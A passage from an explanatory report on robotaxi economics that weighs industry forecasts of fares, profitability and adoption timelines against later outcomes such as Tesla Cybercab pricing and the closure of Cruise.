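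Morgan Stanley's *Robotaxis Enter the Fast Lane* expects a typical robotaxi to make a profit of about 10% on each ride by 2028. S&P Global, as cited by Gridwise, estimates that robotaxis may not provide more rides than human drivers in the United States until about 2041. Both could be right, since robotaxis can be profitable years before there are enough of them to provide most rides.

McKinsey's *Where to next?*, a survey of industry leaders, found that they expected robotaxis to spread on a large scale worldwide in 2030. Two years earlier, they had said 2029. Over those two years, the expected wait shrank by only one year. If it kept shrinking at that pace, it would end in about 2035.

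### How earlier forecasts turned out

ARK Invest, an investment firm, predicted in an early white paper that robotaxis would cost passengers 35 cents a mile. In September 2026, Tesla was charging roughly $1.50 to $2 a mile for Cybercab rides of three to eight miles, according to analysts cited by 定焦One. In the illustrative case, the capital charge and software subscription on a Cybercab come to about 31 cents per paid mile, which would leave about 4 cents of ARK's predicted fare for electricity, insurance, cleaning and everything else. Tesla has set a lower target of 20 cents a mile once it reaches scale.

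A McKinsey article from the time of the pandemic predicted that early robotaxis would cost slightly more than ride-hailing and that the difference would disappear quickly. It estimated that a private robotaxi trip might eventually cost 40% to 50% as much as one with a driver. It also predicted that costs would fall by more than half between 2025 and 2030, or about 13% a year. That rate is still possible, but the starting point was wrong, since by BCG's figures robotaxis in late 2025 cost several times as much as ride-hailing.

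In *Cost-based analysis of autonomous mobility services* (2018), Patrick Bösch and three co-authors in Zurich found that automation could bring the cost of a taxi down to about that of a private car. They assumed that self-driving equipment would add only modestly to a vehicle's price, but it more than doubled the price of Waymo's Jaguar. Their warning that shared fleets would be expensive to clean was more accurate, as cleaning and charging cost nearly as much as remote assistance in the illustrative case.

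General Motors' forecast of about $1 a mile failed instead because Cruise closed before it was large enough to spread its costs. Most of these forecasts described a mature industry reasonably well but gave little weight to the years of small fleets, extra staff and halted services that an operator has to pay for first.
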